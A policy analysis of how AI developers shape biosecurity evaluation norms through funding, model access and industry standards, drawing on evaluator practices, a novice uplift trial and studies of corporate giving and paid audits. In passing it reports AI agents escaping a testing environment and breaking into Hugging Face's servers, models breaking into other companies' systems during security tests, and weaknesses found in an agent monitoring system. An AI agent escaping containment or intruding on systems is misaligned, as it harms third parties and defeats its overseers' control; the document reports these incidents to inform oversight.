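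Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, but they write and justify their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. This resembles California's approach, though the Commission's AI Office can read the unredacted framework. The "state of the art" in a young field is mostly what the leading companies and a few evaluators do. The Georgetown research centre CSET thinks the Code may also indicate which norms will shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide.

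However, the drafters went well beyond the industry's position on outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". Under the Code, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and must give them enough access. This can include access to the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer is exempt if its model is comparably safe to one that has already been assessed, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could cause problems, because a developer that offers poor terms will have more trouble finding an evaluator. The AI Office would have to decide which efforts count as reasonable.

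The law therefore only partly followed company practice. The drafters left the thresholds to the companies but were stricter about who should do the testing. They finished a month before STREAM appeared, so they can't have taken their reporting rules from it, though regulators may later treat it as part of the state of the art.

### What evaluators need from developers

Developers decide how much model access, technical information and time outside evaluators get, and they usually limit all three. Even a government institute may have to accept a refusal, as Britain's did when Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

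Payment is the most obvious source of pressure on evaluators. SecureBio says in its published principles that it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts money that depends on the result. These rules prevent a company from paying a bonus for a good report, but the evaluator may still want to be hired again. Experiments on auditors' pay suggest that it matters who chooses and pays the examiner.

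METR refuses money from AI developers, including donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model credits from the companies it evaluates. It can afford to refuse their money because its other donors are generous. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, more than four times the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio. But METR works mainly on the danger of losing control of AI systems, so its fundraising doesn't show that a biosecurity evaluator could raise as much.

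Refusing payment also doesn't help an evaluator get access to models. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, because a model that refuses every dangerous question reveals its safeguards but very little about what it could explain to somebody who got past them. SecureBio discloses which versions it received and says publicly if it considers the access inadequate, but it can't make a developer provide more.

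The length of an evaluator's access period has a large effect on results. If an evaluator has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular weakness, and the days are independent, its chance of finding it within *n* days is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% after three days and 65% after ten. A developer that allows three days will therefore get a clean report more often than one that allows ten, even if nobody asks the evaluator to be lenient, so it is useful to know the length of the access period as well as the result.

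Developers also have some say over publication, partly for good reasons. A detailed account of a dangerous answer could help an attacker, and companies have real trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out a three-level scheme, developed by its member companies, for what to publish and what to restrict. But a company could use the same arguments to hide a bad result. SecureBio lets developers see its reports in advance and identify confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable findings.

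METR has had similar arrangements. For its first report on risks from AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see unpublished evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public, but METR says they had no editorial control. This seems reasonable, since METR would otherwise have seen much less. However, readers have to trust METR's judgement that seeing the withheld evidence would not have changed their view of the risks.

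The evaluators have published results unfavorable to developers. SecureBio did so with GPT-5.5, and in October 2026 METR reported new vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. This is fairly good evidence that depending on developers for access has not silenced them. It is weaker evidence about groups that developers never invited, or about whether evaluators soften their wording while still reporting all the right numbers.

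### The dispute over contact with METR

In October 2026, there was an argument at OpenAI about the relationship between a developer's staff and an outside evaluator. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions identified in the text.

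OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

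The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers disclosed. The dispute did not concern biology, but it is relevant to biological testing because evaluators learn a great deal from a developer's staff, such as which test results puzzled them and which version of a model is worth examining. If employees think they could be fired for a badly worded message to an evaluator, they will probably tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI had a good reason for these three dismissals.

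### A laboratory trial with industry funding

Developer funding would matter most if it changed results. The best-documented case for checking this is the trial of novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation helped pay for the trial, and six developers helped with its design and operations.

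The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks without human guidance, using materials the researchers had chosen to be safe. Three of the tasks together represented the core work of producing a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

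| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Researchers' advance assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

AI made no statistically significant difference on the main measure. But only nine people succeeded, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

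Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. A later analysis combining all five tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, though its results were also consistent with no improvement. The models were much less helpful with a task involving DNA sequences, where they often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

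A developer could quote the main result in its own favor, so it is fair to ask whether the funding influenced it. The researchers designed the trial on the assumption that AI would more than double the success rate. Expecting a large effect can justify a small trial, which is then likely to miss a modest one. However, experts and experienced forecasters also predicted that AI would more than double the rate, so the assumption was not unusual. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task and changed their main statistical test, but they did both before learning which participants had used AI.

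The companies' cooperation also made the trial a tougher test of their products, because participants used models without the safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. An outside group could not easily have arranged this. The researchers also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, and they emphasise the partial progress that the main measure missed.

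None of this suggests that the funders distorted the result, though they may have had more influence over the choice of question. A trial of novices fits the threshold the companies agree on, whereas a trial of experienced biologists would have addressed a danger on which they have not agreed. One trial cannot reveal sponsorship bias. Detecting it would require comparing many industry-funded studies with independent ones, and there are far too few trials of this kind to do that.

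The trial is also old for this field. It began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 became available on August 7, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last week. Since then, frontier models have outscored every expert SecureBio has tested. The trial's paper notes that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions, both weaknesses of the models in the trial.

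Most of this newer evidence consists of scores and demonstrations, and the trial shows that a high score may not lead to success in the lab. The models it tested had also scored well, and the researchers chose them partly on their Virology Capabilities Test results. But it would be unwise to reassure a minister about the models on sale in December 2026 by citing what novices failed to do with models from mid-2025.

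### Could the norms have come from anyone else?

Against much of this criticism, defenders of the developers argue persuasively that somebody had to write the first tests, and that the developers had the models, the data and an urgent need for an answer. OpenAI had experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous knowledge before releasing it in March 2023, when neither Britain nor the United States had a government institute for testing AI. If the companies had waited for an official standard, they would have released several generations of models without any biological tests.

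This is true of unreleased closed models, but outsiders could always study models that anyone could use or download. Of the three evaluations from 2023 on the Forum's list, only OpenAI's came from a developer. One of the others examined whether releasing a model's weights might give people access to dangerous biological agents. The developers' advantage was that only they could see a model before the public did and without its safeguards.

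AI developers can choose to give governments early access to their models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given American and British government institutes early versions of o3, which the American institute tested for biological and cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute sets its own testing priorities, which include chemical and biological misuse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the EU, has published guidance on good practice for outside evaluators. Governments now have enough expertise that companies are no longer the only ones able to write the rules.

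Developers are still trying to help write evaluation norms, and OpenAI says so openly. It published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* in May 2026, saying it hoped the recommendations would "help inform emerging standards". OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's testing partnerships with the American and British institutes as a foundation for practices that others can standardise. Much of the playbook's advice is sensible, such as disclosing which tools a model could use during a test. But OpenAI also wants outside testing to foster trust in its own evaluations, which *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives as one aim of inviting outside experts.

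This evidence supports the claim that developers set evaluation norms, but it suggests that their biosecurity spending played a smaller role. Developers gained most of their influence by writing thresholds, publishing model reports and controlling access, none of which required a grant. Money mattered to the Forum's work and the laboratory trial, and it helps sustain evaluators such as SecureBio. Personal connections may matter as much. Luca Righetti co-wrote both STREAM and the trial. Jasper Götting, first author on the Virology Capabilities Test, sat on the trial's adjudication committee, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for the EU Code, commented on its manuscript. With so few specialists, similar ideas would probably appear in many documents whoever funded the work.

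Reformers have proposed changing both how evaluators are paid and how they get access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends directly on the company it is testing. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would start the fund and so have considerable influence over it. A regulator could instead collect the money and assign the evaluators, so that developers would still pay but could no longer choose who tests them.

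Compulsory access would probably do more good than new funding arrangements, because an evaluator has much less reason to please a developer that cannot turn it away. The EU Code is a partial step toward compulsory access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The same powers would be useful in biology, but regulators would need to vet the evaluators carefully, because attackers would want a model without safeguards.

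Work on the next set of norms has already begun. NTI (2026) has a working group with SecureBio and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, on how to make the results of biological evaluations comparable. Two of the three partners have received money from OpenAI or its Foundation. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published in July, sets out the industry's first thoughts on a newer danger, which is that an AI agent able to operate specialised biology software may have abilities that separate tests of the agent and the software would miss. In 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies could have written the first paper on such a subject, but this time the government institutes could have. If they leave the definitions to the Forum again, lack of access to the models will be a much weaker excuse.

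## Studies of other industries: corporate giving and paid-for testing

AI developers have funded too few biosecurity projects for anyone to measure how the money affects its recipients. But other industries have spent decades giving to charities, sponsoring research and hiring their own inspectors, and researchers have studied hundreds of these donors and thousands of recipients. These studies give some idea of how large such effects usually are and how much data it takes to detect them.

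### Charity that follows politicians

Many large American companies have charitable foundations, which must list their grants on public tax returns. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues used these returns to test whether corporate charity follows political interests. They studied 324 foundations linked to S&P 500 and Fortune 500 companies between 1998 and 2014. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year.

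A bank might give to charities in New York because its employees live there, while New York's representatives might join the Financial Services Committee because finance matters to their voters. Gifts and committee seats would then go together even if the bank had no interest in influencing anyone. Bertrand and colleagues therefore studied changes in committee membership. They used lobbying records to identify the issues that mattered most to each company and the committees that dealt with them. They then checked whether a foundation gave more than it usually did to charities in a representative's district when that representative sat on a relevant committee. They also allowed for changes in the foundation's overall giving and for anything that made a district more attractive to every donor at once.

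Charity did follow the committee seats. When the number of relevant issues a representative covered rose by 1%, the foundation's giving in the district rose by about 0.04%. Campaign contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC) rose by about 0.64%. These two numbers lead to an estimate of how much of the charity was political. Suppose that a share *s* of it is political and responds to committee seats as strongly as PAC money does, while the rest does not respond at all. Then

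0.637 × *s* = 0.040

and *s* is about 6.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% to 10.4%. American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political part would be roughly $1.13 billion, or two and a half times what PACs gave to candidates in a year.

The calculation assumes that a committee seat raises the value of charity and campaign money to the company by the same proportion. If the seat raised the value of campaign money twice as much as that of charity, the political share would be 12.6%. The tax returns also leave out gifts that companies make directly rather than through a foundation. Companies do not have to disclose who receives these gifts, so a company that wanted to hide a gift would probably make it directly.

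The 6.3% is an average over many thousands of gifts, most of which probably had no political purpose, so it does not imply that about $1.1 million of the SecureBio grant was political. A particular grant could be entirely political or not political at all. The figure also measures only one kind of influence, in which a company pleases a legislator by helping charities that the legislator's voters like, and few voters are attached to a wastewater monitoring project. The effect was strongest for education and social services, and was not significant for health or environmental charities.

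Another result in the same paper is closer to the situation in biosecurity. A nonprofit was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant if a member of Congress sat on its board, after allowing for its state, size and field. A company was also more likely to give to the same charity when the politician on the charity's board dealt with more of the company's issues. In the strictest test of this, each extra issue raised the chance of a grant by about 3.5%. This makes it less likely that the link arises only because politicians join the boards of well-known charities, which attract donors anyway. Biosecurity experts often move between nonprofits and government, so an AI developer could also prefer organisations with good connections.

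Nobody could repeat this study on AI developers, because it relies on hundreds of companies with different interests and on regular turnover in committee seats. There are only a few AI developers, they deal with many of the same officials, and their interests change at about the same time. The OpenAI Foundation also differs from the foundations in the study because it controls OpenAI, whereas those foundations were set up by companies.

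### What grantees tell regulators

A grant in the right district shows where a company wanted goodwill, but not what the recipient did afterwards. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines what recipients did, using the public comments that American agencies must generally invite and consider before they finish a new rule. It matches comments from 2003 to 2016 with records of foundation grants. The data include 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a corporate grant and commented at least once.

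Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of donor and recipient with the same pair at other times, because a drug company will naturally fund health charities and both will comment on health rules anyway. A grant in the same year or the year before made the two 76% more likely to comment on the same rule. The chance remained small, since an average pair does so in only 0.175% of years and a recent grant added 0.133 percentage points. The relative increase was still 46% after allowing for years in which either organisation was unusually active.

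The timing helps rule out a shared interest as the whole explanation. If a company and a charity had both become interested in mortgage rules, for example, the company would probably make grants to the charity shortly after their comments as well as shortly before. In the strictest comparison, grants made the year after the comments had no such link.

They also compared the wording with software that turned each comment into a set of word frequencies, giving more weight to unusual words, and calculated how close the two sets were. After a grant, the recipient's comment was closer to the donor's than was normal for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. If similarity follows a bell curve, that would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate is imprecise enough that a 95% confidence interval would include zero.

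Similar words can express opposite opinions, so the researchers separately measured how negative each comment was. Grants had no systematic effect on whether donor and recipient matched in tone. The recipients were therefore probably not borrowing the donors' vocabulary to attack them, but this result is not evidence that donors and recipients agreed more after the grant.

Regulators seem to pay more attention to a company when its grantees also comment on a proposed rule. Agencies publish a discussion of the comments alongside each final rule. When a recent grantee had also commented, this discussion was closer to the company's own comment by 16% of a standard deviation, compared with other companies commenting on the same rule. In agencies that often name commenters, the company's name came up about a third more often. These results hardly changed after accounting for what the company spent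 on lobbying that agency. But an agency can discuss a company's argument at length and still reject it in the final rule.

A long-standing friendship between a company and a nonprofit is an unlikely explanation, since the comparison is within the same pair. But companies may still look for nonprofits that happen to agree with them about a new rule, and fund them at just that moment. Bertrand and colleagues call this "comments facilitation", as opposed to "comments for sale", in which the nonprofit changes its position for the money. They think such precise targeting would be difficult, but their data can't fully separate the two.

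They also found both kinds of behaviour in cases collected from journalists, court files and leaked documents. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry appears to have changed its position. It had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but began describing the scientific evidence as "unclear" around the time it received $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. The Mobil Foundation, by contrast, had no need to change anyone's mind when it gave $15,000 to a marine scientist's research station. It recorded the "Benefits to Mobil" of most of its 1994 grants, and for this one it explained that the scientist's findings were already generally supportive of the oil industry. These are only the cases that came to light, so they don't show how common such grants are.

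Facilitation can mislead regulators even if every comment is sincere. An official who hears the same argument from an oil company and a marine research station will reasonably give it more weight than if the company had made it alone. The official does not know that the company funded only one side's participation.

Some of the study's details suggest that the effects would be weaker in biosecurity, and others that they would be stronger. Nonprofits that do research or policy work seemed less responsive to grants than others, which is mildly reassuring about organisations like SecureBio and NTI, though the result was barely significant. The link between grants and comments was stronger in industries dominated by a few companies and for rules that attracted many comments from nonprofits. A few companies dominate frontier AI, and rules for it would probably attract many such comments.

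Developers also publicise their biosecurity grants, whereas the ties in the American study were hard for officials to find. This makes officials less likely to mistake a grantee for an independent source, but they still could, because an official reading a submission about DNA screening may not remember that OpenAI funded its author. Grantees could solve most of this problem by listing their developer funding, including model credits, at the top of each submission.

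There are so few grants that a similar study of AI could only compare a handful of submissions from before and after the money arrived. If NTI dropped a demand for compulsory model testing soon after its OpenAI award, the award could explain it, but so could a change of staff or a new law. And if a grantee decided not to comment at all, there would be no later submission to compare.

### Sponsored research in medicine

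Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether paying for research affects the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method. Researchers collect the trials in a medical field, group them by who paid, and compare the outcomes. They have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. The ratios below compare manufacturer-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with trials that had other funding. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

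| Outcome | Ratio, sponsored to other trials | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

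If 50 of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, one would expect about 63 of 100 sponsored trials to find the same. Cochrane rates the evidence for this as moderate in quality and the evidence on the trials' conclusions as low.

The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect. For instance, a company can run an impeccable trial that compares its new drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the old drug.

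Some of the difference could also have an innocent explanation. Drug companies abandon many unpromising products early, so the ones that reach a large trial may be more likely to work than the treatments universities choose to test. But this would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials matched their own results less often.

Openness may not be enough to stop industry-funded trials from favouring their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of the trials that industry alone funded and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of trials whose full protocol was available and 84.0% of those whose protocol was not. Only 50 trials lacked an available protocol, so this difference may be due to chance, but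 there is no sign that publishing the protocol made results less favourable.

The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the laboratory trial of novices, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. But the medical evidence suggests that a registered trial can still produce results that favour its sponsor because of decisions made before registration, such as what to compare and whom to recruit.

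The 27% figure should not be applied to AI, though. In a drug trial, everybody knows which result the company wants. An AI developer might prefer a finding of low or high risk, depending on its situation, so there is no agreed way to label an uplift study "favourable". Uplift studies also have no standard outcome. One measures the number of laboratory tasks completed, another measures the number of correct answers about virology, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

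The comparison of results with conclusions would still work, because it does not depend on what the sponsor wants. Reviewers could read the results of a study of AI and biological risk without its conclusions or funders' names, write their own conclusions, and compare them with the published ones. They would need security vetting, since some of the results are too dangerous to publish. A dozen studies would be enough to catch a flagrant case but far too few to detect the 17% difference that the medical reviewers found.

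### Choosing the questions

A funder can influence what a field knows just by choosing which studies happen, even if it doesn't influence the studies themselves. Suppose officials are worried about two weak points, the screening of DNA orders and the safeguards on AI models. Both are equally weak, and half of all careful studies of either one find a serious problem. Neutral funders pay for four studies of each, so officials read about two serious problems in screening and two in safeguards.

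A developer then pays for six more studies of screening, all excellent. Officials now read about five serious problems in screening and still only two in safeguards. All these findings are true, and reviewing the studies individually would reveal no bias. But an official who judges a danger by how often it appears in the literature will think screening is a much bigger worry than safeguards.

The official could avoid the mistake by comparing rates, since five problems in ten studies is the same rate as two in four. This is hard in biosecurity because researchers keep many results confidential, and an outsider may not know how many studies there were.

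The developer in the example has done some good, because its studies found three real problems that somebody can now fix. Whether it has also done harm depends on what the researchers would otherwise have worked on. If it would have been something unrelated, the public has gained three findings, and the only downside is the risk of confusing an official. But if working on screening kept them from doing three of the safeguard studies, the public has lost most of its information about safeguards. This second case is plausible because few people are qualified to do the work.

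*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a 2018 review of 36 papers by Fabbri and colleagues, found evidence that industries do steer research in this way. Nineteen of the papers compared the topics of sponsored and other research, and found that industry tends to favour questions about marketable products and activities. Seven used companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the industry's legal and policy positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could affect their priorities.

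The preference for things that somebody can sell fits OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme quite well, since the programme supports projects that use OpenAI's own model. It doesn't fit the SecureBio grant, because OpenAI doesn't sell wastewater monitoring. The second pattern, a preference for topics that support a policy position, is more worrying for biosecurity. The summaries of OpenAI's 14 policy grants don't mention compulsory testing or liability, which is consistent with this pattern but doesn't establish it.

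AI policy experts also mention this kind of influence most often. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a way for the industry to gain influence, and 13 identified advocacy. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, nine the industry's control over information, seven the media, and seven officials' deference to high-status people in the industry. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

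Biosecurity grants could work through several of these channels, particularly agenda-setting and academic research. But the seventeen experts interviewed described what they suspected, and the study did not measure what happened. They may also share the same mistakes if they read the same newsletters. The study was not about biosecurity, and it came out before the large grants now in dispute. It is more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding whether the critics are right. Among other things, Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research, which would help against a biased agenda in either direction.

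### Inspectors who depend on the inspected

The best experiment on paid-for testing comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules against cheating included a limit of three consecutive years with the same auditor and the threat of losing one's licence, but they seem to have had little effect. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

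Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years, leaving the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
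- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. At those plants, auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of cases. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

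Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants they had been assigned to than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at the plants under the new rules was lower by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most reason to cut pollution, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off the electricity, for plants far above the limit.

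Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from offering a bribe. Back-checks alone would be weak if lenient auditors still got more business. An auditor assigned at random would still skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

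The old system in Gujarat resembles AI testing, where developers choose their outside evaluators and often pay them. But there is no evidence that evaluators of AI models invent results, and SecureBio and METR have published findings unwelcome to developers. If AI evaluators are already honest, reform could not produce the 80% fall in false reports seen in Gujarat. The more plausible problem in AI is milder, such as cautious wording or reluctance to run one more test, and nobody has measured how common that is.

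Each part of the reform would also need some changes before it suited AI:

| Part of the reform | Problem it addressed in Gujarat | What it would need for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants could shop for a lenient auditor | Enough vetted evaluators, and a duty on developers to admit whoever is sent |
| Central payment | Fees were too low and could depend on the report | A levy on developers, or public money |
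| Back-checks | Auditors could make up readings | A stored copy of the exact model and safeguards that the first team tested |
| Pay for accuracy | Honest work earned nothing extra | An agreed measure of accuracy |

Back-checks are in one way easier for AI. A developer can keep an identical copy of a model for the second team, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest readings can differ. But AI evaluations are few, which makes random back-checks less likely to reach a dishonest evaluator. If each result had a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsified 15 readings would have a 96% chance of facing at least one check on them, compared with 49% for an evaluator who slanted three reports a year. With so few important evaluations, a regulator could reasonably repeat all of them.

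Random assignment needs a reasonable number of testers. The Gujarat sample had 42 audit firms working in the first year. Only a handful of organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and a government would not want to expand the list quickly, because the work involves access to models without their safeguards. With only two qualified evaluators, random assignment would not change much, although it would still stop the developer from choosing.

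Paying AI evaluators for accuracy could backfire. Two competent laboratories measuring the same smoke should get roughly the same number, but finding out what an AI model can do takes skill and persistence. If one team finds a dangerous ability that another misses, a formula like the one in Gujarat would rate the first team as inaccurate and cut its pay. Rewarding evaluators for finding problems that others can confirm would be better, though it might encourage them to exaggerate small ones.

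The fall in pollution is the hardest result to reproduce in AI. Plants became cleaner because accurate reports went to a regulator that had legal limits to enforce and often punished violations. No law sets a similar limit on how much biological help a model may give, and under California's SB 53 each developer writes its own threshold. More honest testing would still inform the public, but a developer could release a model despite an accurate and alarming report.

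A government institute could still run a small trial without a new law if a few developers agreed. For each new model, the developer would choose one evaluator and the institute another, and both would run the same biological tests on the same version for the same number of days. If the evaluators chosen by developers kept writing milder reports, that would be the first direct evidence of the bias that critics suspect. Ten or twenty models might be enough to reveal a large difference, and developers now release them often enough that the trial would not take very long.

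## A grant examined closely: OpenAI Foundation money for SecureBio

SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation in August 2026. The grant went to its Detection division, which watches for outbreaks. Its other division, AI, tests models from OpenAI and other developers for biological danger. Jeff Kaufman, who leads Detection, gave his reasons for taking the money and his doubts about it in *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding*, and then argued with readers who thought accepting it was a mistake.

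The idea for the grant began inside OpenAI. In May 2025 Kaufman spoke to Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at the company and wanted to prepare for models that could seriously help someone start a pandemic. Kaufman's colleagues responded, "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" He thought this was largely fair, but other developers were pushing ahead too, so the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba. Shavit and Zaremba then moved to the Foundation and continued the talks from there. Kaufman believes the Foundation makes its own decisions, but it inherited this relationship from the company.

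### What the money buys

SecureBio's laboratory reads whatever DNA and RNA it finds in wastewater and nasal swabs, a technique called metagenomic sequencing. Software then checks the sequences for anything worrying, including signs of an engineered virus. SecureBio believes it has already shown that the method works, with earlier support from Coefficient Giving and others. But getting from a sample to a result someone could act on takes fourteen days, and the grant pays for a year's work to cut that to three.

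Eleven days matter a lot in a growing outbreak. If infections doubled every five days (a hypothetical rate), about 4.6 times as many people would have caught the disease by day fourteen as by day three.

Most of the improvement needs no new science. SecureBio plans to transport samples faster, automate their preparation, process more of them in parallel and use extra computing power when a batch of data arrives. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has processed far fewer because the sequencing machines' disposable parts are expensive. Some of the grant will therefore buy supplies for an existing laboratory. This is good evidence of a real need that model credits could not have met.

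The target is 80 billion read pairs a week. A read pair is two short stretches of genetic code from the ends of the same fragment. The volume matters because a new virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. If that share is *p* and the laboratory reads *N* pairs, the chance of detecting the virus at least once is roughly 1 − e^(−*pN*). For a virus that accounts for one pair in 20 billion, the chance is 63% with 20 billion pairs and 98% with 80 billion. One fragment would rarely be enough to raise an alarm, so in practice the laboratory needs to read still more pairs.

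SecureBio will also extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities, check that the system doesn't miss whole classes of virus, and have its own staff and outside consultants try to beat it. A system that could reliably protect a whole country would cost much more. SecureBio hopes to show governments and philanthropists that fast detection is possible and give them a clearer idea of what it would cost.

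### The protections

SecureBio keeps the grant in a separate account and can spend it only on Detection, a restriction that SecureBio wanted and the Foundation made a condition of the grant. The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables, and nobody in Detection reviews the AI division's evaluations before publication. The grant puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can research, publish or say. According to Kaufman, Shavit was very clear that the Foundation did not want to influence the evaluations, and asked to see SecureBio's conflict-of-interest policies to make sure they were strong enough.

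These rules deal well with direct interference. Nobody at the Foundation has a contractual right to delay a report, and the grant does not pay the evaluators' salaries. When SecureBio announced the grant, it even reminded readers that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just broken into other companies' systems during security tests, which suggests it is not afraid of offending its funder.

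Even with a separate account, the grant could free up money for SecureBio's other work. If SecureBio had planned to spend $2 million of its general funds on Detection, it could use the grant for that instead and give the $2 million to the AI division without breaking any condition. There is no sign that it has done so, and separate budgets make it less likely. SecureBio could remove the doubt by publishing how each division's other income changed after the grant.

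The barrier also doesn't stop the evaluators from knowing about the money. The AI division's leaders knew about the possible grant while it was pending, and Kaufman talked to the AI team at length before accepting it. He says they repeatedly encouraged him to take it because they did not expect it to affect their work. They may well be right, but they still know that their colleagues could lose this funding.

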